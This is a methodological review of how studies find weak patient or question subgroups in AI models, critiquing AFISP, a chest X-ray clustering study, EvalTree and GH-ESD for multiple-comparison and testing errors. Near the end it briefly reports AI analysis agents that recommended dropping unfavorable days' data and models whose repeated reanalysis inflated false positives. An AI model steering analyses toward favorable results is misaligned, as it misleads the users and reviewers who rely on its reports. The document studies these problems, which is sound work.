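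*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, which looks for groups of hospital patients on whom a risk model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* clusters chest X-rays to show where a model misjudges whether the heart is enlarged. *EvalTree* arranges benchmark questions in a tree of capabilities and flags the branches on which a language model scores low. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest where an object detector might fail, such as on a "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and keeps the suggestions that fit the detector's errors.

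| | AFISP | Chest X-rays | EvalTree | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the search covers | Rules with up to three of 91 patient features | 15 clusters, from image features and the model's predictions | Nodes in a tree of capabilities | Written descriptions of error patterns |
| Data searched | 60,998 hospital encounters | 22,263 validation images | A profiling set, such as 4,000 MATH problems | About 12,000 images |
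| Number of slices | 13 reported, number tested not given | 15, all reported | Number of nodes tested not given | 102 in the detection experiment |
| Test | One-sided z-test of the AUC against 0.944 | Each cluster against all other images | Binomial test against a chosen threshold | Largest slope above 0.2, or a rank correlation with p < 0.05 |
| Correction | Holm | Bonferroni | None | None by default |
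| Measured again on unseen items | No | Yes, on 22,281 test images | Yes, for the weak nodes as a group | No separate data described |

### A search and a test on the same patients

AFISP first finds the tenth of encounters with the highest expected loss given the 91 features. It then trains a random forest to separate these encounters from the rest, and extracts simple rules from the forest, such as "sepsis and anemia". Finally, it keeps the rules that select patients for whom the risk model's AUC is significantly below 0.944, the AUC of a simpler baseline model. The risk model's AUC was 0.986 overall and between 0.81 and 0.93 in the 13 reported groups.

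All three steps used the same encounters, so a group could make the list partly by chance. Holm's correction would account for this only if it covered every rule the search could have produced. Slice Finder, which Subbaswamy and colleagues ran on the same data, had 34,716 possible rules with at most two conditions. That implies about three million with three, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a shortfall of about 5.5 standard errors.

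The article's confidence intervals are enough to apply this standard. Five of the 13 groups are 6 to 9 standard errors below 0.944, so chance is very unlikely to explain them, if the normal approximation holds that far out. Two more are close to the threshold, and two are about 4.4 standard errors below 0.944. The last four are only 1.8 to 2.7 below and would fail. The measured gaps may still be too large, because a search through three million equal and unrelated slices would exaggerate the worst one by about 5 standard errors. For the weakest group, patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease, that is 0.08 out of a measured shortfall of 0.13.

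Subbaswamy and colleagues report corrected p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups, which is inconsistent with their confidence intervals. For patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the AUC is 0.92 with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes 0.944. The one-sided p-value should be about 0.03 before any correction. The reported p-values are probably so small because the z-test treated 100 bootstrap AUCs as 100 independent measurements, which would make the standard error ten times too small. Such a test would give ever smaller p-values as the number of resamples grew, even though resampling doesn't add patients.

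They also say that all 13 groups were among the 748 slices that Slice Finder flagged, but two of the groups have fewer than 400 patients, the minimum set for Slice Finder, so the overlap can't have been complete. Both tools also used the same patients, so a chance pattern in that sample would mislead both. Nor are the 13 groups separate findings. For example, 1,095 of the 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure are also in the group "acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis".

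The threshold is the baseline model's AUC over all patients, and the baseline may do even worse than the newer model on patients with sepsis. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the newer model is worse than the baseline for anyone.

Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the groups outside their hospital network, but they had held out records from four hospitals when training the original model. They used these records to retrain the model, but measuring the 13 groups on them first would have been an honest test.

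### Slices that depend on the model's answers

The X-ray study followed the honest procedure. The researchers fitted the clusters on the validation images, then assigned the test images to those clusters and measured the accuracy gaps on them. In 11 of the 15 clusters, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the other images. Cluster accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 (the abstract gives 0.90 as the upper end), compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for groups defined by recorded features such as age and sex. Chance in the search for clusters can't explain gaps this large on test images, unless the two sets shared patients.

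The gaps are harder to interpret because the clustering used the model's own predictions. In the weakest cluster, the model called almost every heart enlarged, so it was right about 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Accuracy in such a cluster is the share of the model's positive calls that are right. The study's overall figures (47% sensitivity, 94% specificity and 87% accuracy) imply that this share is about 58% across the whole test set. The cluster's 61% accuracy is therefore roughly what you would get by grouping the images the model calls positive. The researchers found no recorded patient or image feature that explained this cluster.

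The same cluster had the only significant gap in AUC, 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall. This gap may also come from how the cluster was formed, since ranking cases is harder among images that all have high scores.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), has a more extreme example. Accuracy was 5% in one cluster of 738 skin lesions. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so a model that called all of them malignant would score 2%.

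Such slices can be useful warnings. For example, a hospital could tell its doctors to double-check the model's positive predictions. But these slices don't show that the model does worse on some kind of patient, which is how most readers would understand "hidden subgroup".

### Thresholds instead of corrections

EvalTree tests at the 5% level whether the accuracy at each node is below a threshold the user chooses. It flags a node if accuracy is significantly below the threshold at that node and at every direct child with at least 20 questions. It doesn't correct for the number of nodes, as the paper acknowledges, and the user is supposed to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

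Setting the threshold well below the model's overall accuracy prevents most false weaknesses in large nodes. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% on every capability. With a threshold of 80%, a node with 100 questions is flagged as weak by chance 3.4% of the time. With a threshold of 70%, this happens about once in 100,000 times. False weaknesses are more likely in small nodes. At the 70% threshold, a node with 20 questions is flagged if the model gets 10 or fewer right, which happens 0.26% of the time. If the tree divides 4,000 questions into 200 such nodes, the chance of at least one false weakness is about 40%. The threshold also gives little protection if many capabilities have a true accuracy close to it.

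On the test sets, scores on questions under the flagged nodes were generally below the threshold. This supports the method but doesn't confirm any particular weakness. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The example doesn't include the number of questions behind either figure, so a reader can't calculate a standard error.

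When EvalTree compares two language models, a third model judges each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The binomial test counts the two verdicts as separate observations. If the judge always gives the same verdict both times, the test uses twice the sample size it should, and its actual risk of a false discovery is about 12% instead of 5%.

### A slope without a p-value

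GH-ESD requires p < 0.05 only in a variant of the method, which also requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5. The default rule has no p-value:

1. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the suggested error pattern, from 0 to 1.
2. The tool sorts the objects that score above 0.5 and slides a window along them.
3. In each window it fits a straight line that relates the detector's errors to the scores.
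4. It keeps the pattern if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2.

Suppose 100 objects have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the detector misses 20% of them regardless of score. A line fitted through all 100 would have a slope above 0.2 by chance about 24% of the time. Slopes vary much more in shorter windows, and with five separate windows of 20 objects, at least one slope would exceed 0.2 about 96% of the time. So the rule provides almost no protection against chance findings in a sample of this size.

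As described, the method draws its suggestions from a language model's general knowledge and from image captions, not from the detector's errors. The suggestions are therefore similar to slices named in advance, and a test of each pattern, corrected for multiple comparisons, would not require splitting the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the rank-correlation variant gave stable results under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

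The benchmark can't measure how often the tool reports chance patterns, because it lacks the scattered errors that cause most false discoveries. Experts defined 42 error patterns, and the researchers replaced the models' answers with correct ones outside those patterns.

They also retrained a detector with extra weight on images that matched the bicycle pattern. Average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. However, the ordinary retraining used a learning rate one-fifth as high, so the extra weight on the slice may not explain the whole difference.

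### Common faults after a split

A report can describe a split and still give the wrong gap. The table shows the direction of each error and its size in the running example, which has 40 topics and 50 held-out questions per topic.

| Fault | Effect on the reported gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of questions in both halves | Too large | If half of the held-out questions have a copy in the discovery half, the worst of 40 equal topics scores 73.9% on average instead of 80% |
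| Opening the held-out half again after a failed test | Too large | Trying up to three equal topics raises the false discovery risk from 5% to 14% |
| Choosing the split seed by its result | Too large or too small, as the evaluator prefers | For a topic with 70 right answers out of 100, the most extreme of ten splits gives about 63% or 77% |
| Redefining the slice after the test | Usually too large | Dropping the best of four equal tags lowers the score by about 4 points |
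| A grader that makes mistakes in the slice | Same direction as the mistakes | Marking 10% of right answers wrong lowers a true 80% to 72% in both halves |

If questions in the discovery half have near-copies in the held-out half, a slice that looked weak by chance will tend to look weak again. In the table's example, a nominal 5% test would make a false discovery about 26% of the time. If only a fifth of the held-out questions had copies, the risk would still be 11%. The chest X-ray study gives the sizes of its three image sets but doesn't state that each patient's images were kept in the same set. For the skin data, Bissoto and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting by patient rather than by image.

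Overlap between the test questions and the model's training data raises scores, so it can hide a weakness in a slice with many questions that overlap. It can also make a slice of entirely new questions look weak by comparison.

An evaluator can end up reusing held-out data even if they never test the same slice twice. To compare EvalTree with other methods, the researchers generated many lists of weaknesses with different thresholds and measured each list on the test set. Their graphs show the lowest accuracy that any sufficiently long list reached. The lowest of many measurements is partly luck, so the graphs somewhat overstate how severe the weaknesses are, for every method. Bissoto and colleagues chose how much weight to give the model's predictions by looking at graphs of the performance gap and of how well the clusters matched known features. They don't say which images the graphs came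 from. If the graphs came from the test images, the choice of weight was part of the search.

A reader can sometimes spot a seed that was chosen for its result. For a topic fixed in advance, the two halves split the same 100 questions, so a held-out score of 63% means that the discovery half scored 77%. An honest search normally produces a smaller gap in the held-out half than in the discovery half. A larger held-out gap can happen by chance, but it is a good reason to ask when the evaluator fixed the seed.

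Redefining a slice is harder to spot because the final description can sound natural. "Contract law, excluding leases" might be a sensible category, or the evaluators might have excluded leases because that tag had the highest held-out score. Only a dated record of the original description can show whether they added the exclusion after seeing the scores.

### Mistakes by the grader

Splitting the data doesn't correct a grader's bias against a topic, because the grader makes the same mistakes in both halves. Extra questions don't correct it either. Searching for slices with low marks makes the problem worse, because some of those marks are low only where the grader is harsh. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrate a similar effect in refugee resettlement. Researchers who assign refugees to cities can't observe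 how a person would have done in another city, so they use a model to predict it. Bastani and colleagues simulated a setting in which no assignment could do better than a random one, but a standard evaluation still showed a gain in employment of about 60%. They also prove that training a second model on separate data doesn't solve the problem in general, because both models can be wrong about the same people in the same direction.

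Human graders can also cause false weaknesses. EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low in Chatbot Arena votes on the branch of its tree about ethical and inclusive communication, below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. New votes from similar voters would probably have shown the same false weakness.

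In the GH-ESD experiments, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both suggested error patterns and judged whether the reported patterns matched the experts' patterns. It judged 74% of the 102 patterns relevant. If it tends to accept its own wording, that figure is too high, and a larger benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem.

The remedy is to have people check some of the marks. In the contract law example, a lawyer who reread the 14 rejected answers would find that about four were right. The lawyer should also check some accepted answers, since lenient grading can hide a weakness. Some answers on other topics need checking too, because if the grader rejects 10% of right answers everywhere, the model's scores are too low but most of the gap between topics disappears.

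### False findings by AI agents

AI agents can now run the whole search, from proposing slices to writing the report. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that look for patterns in another model's behavior, such as a tendency to write overlong summaries of novels. Existing methods often had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%.

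The researchers then gave each method half of its queries for the search and used the other half to test the reported patterns on new queries. They applied a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure called eBH, which remains valid however the tests depend on each other. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes in advance.

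The procedure finds the largest k for which the kth-largest e-value is at least K/(kα), where K is the number of patterns allowed for and α is the accepted false discovery rate. It then flags the k patterns with the largest e-values. With κ = 0.5, ten patterns and a rate of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, which corresponds to a p-value of at most 0.000025. The Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff in the same case is a p-value of 0.01. Madras and colleagues used a somewhat less strict version of the procedure.

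The actual false discovery rates fell to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new queries and how much from eBH. The researchers' own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost power by correcting for the number of patterns the agent actually tests. The tradeoff is that the agent gets only a coarse summary of the evidence for each pattern while it decides what to test next.

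He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured false positives by giving each of eleven language models data from 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The models had ten rounds to revise their analysis and could see the estimated effect each time.

| Analysis | 95% intervals that wrongly excluded zero |
|---|---|
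| The model's choice after ten rounds on the same data | 11.1% |
| The model's first analysis, before it saw any results | 7.5% |
| Each batch of data analyzed by a method fixed before the model saw that batch | 6.8% |

The nominal rate is 5%, so the search accounts for only part of the excess. The models were adjusting one estimate of one overall effect, and their successive analyses gave similar results. An agent that searched 40 unrelated topics for a weakness would have far more chances to make a false discovery. The batch method in the last row also suits a fixed target better than a search for slices, because the final average would mix the gaps of different slices if the agent changed the slice between batches.

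Agents can also encourage a user's wishful thinking. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help users analyze product experiments. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended questionable steps such as removing the data from unfavorable days. The company now audits completed sessions for this kind of search for a favorable result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) offers some positive evidence. In its two case studies, reviewers read the agents' code and raw logs and found no misrepresented results. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative findings. Two case studies are too few to estimate how often agents behave this way.

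Preregistering an analysis offers less protection in studies of language models, because anyone can run the analysis on the model before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. For a claim about one particular model's weak slice, testing that model on newly written questions is closer to ordinary preregistration.

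Agents have one advantage over people who search by eye, because software can log every query and chart an agent makes and count the slices it examined.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about a weak slice if the evaluator reports:

- the rule that defines the slice, when they fixed it, and whether it uses the model's output;
- which items they searched and which they used for the test, how they kept related items together, and when they chose the random seed;
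- how many slices they searched and how many they tested, with the estimates for every tested slice;
- the reference, the tolerance, the test and the correction;
- the held-out gap with its confidence interval, and the number of items and separate sources in the slice;
- every earlier use of the held-out scores;
- who or what graded the answers, and how often people disagreed with the grades inside and outside the slice;
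- the full log, if an AI agent ran the search.
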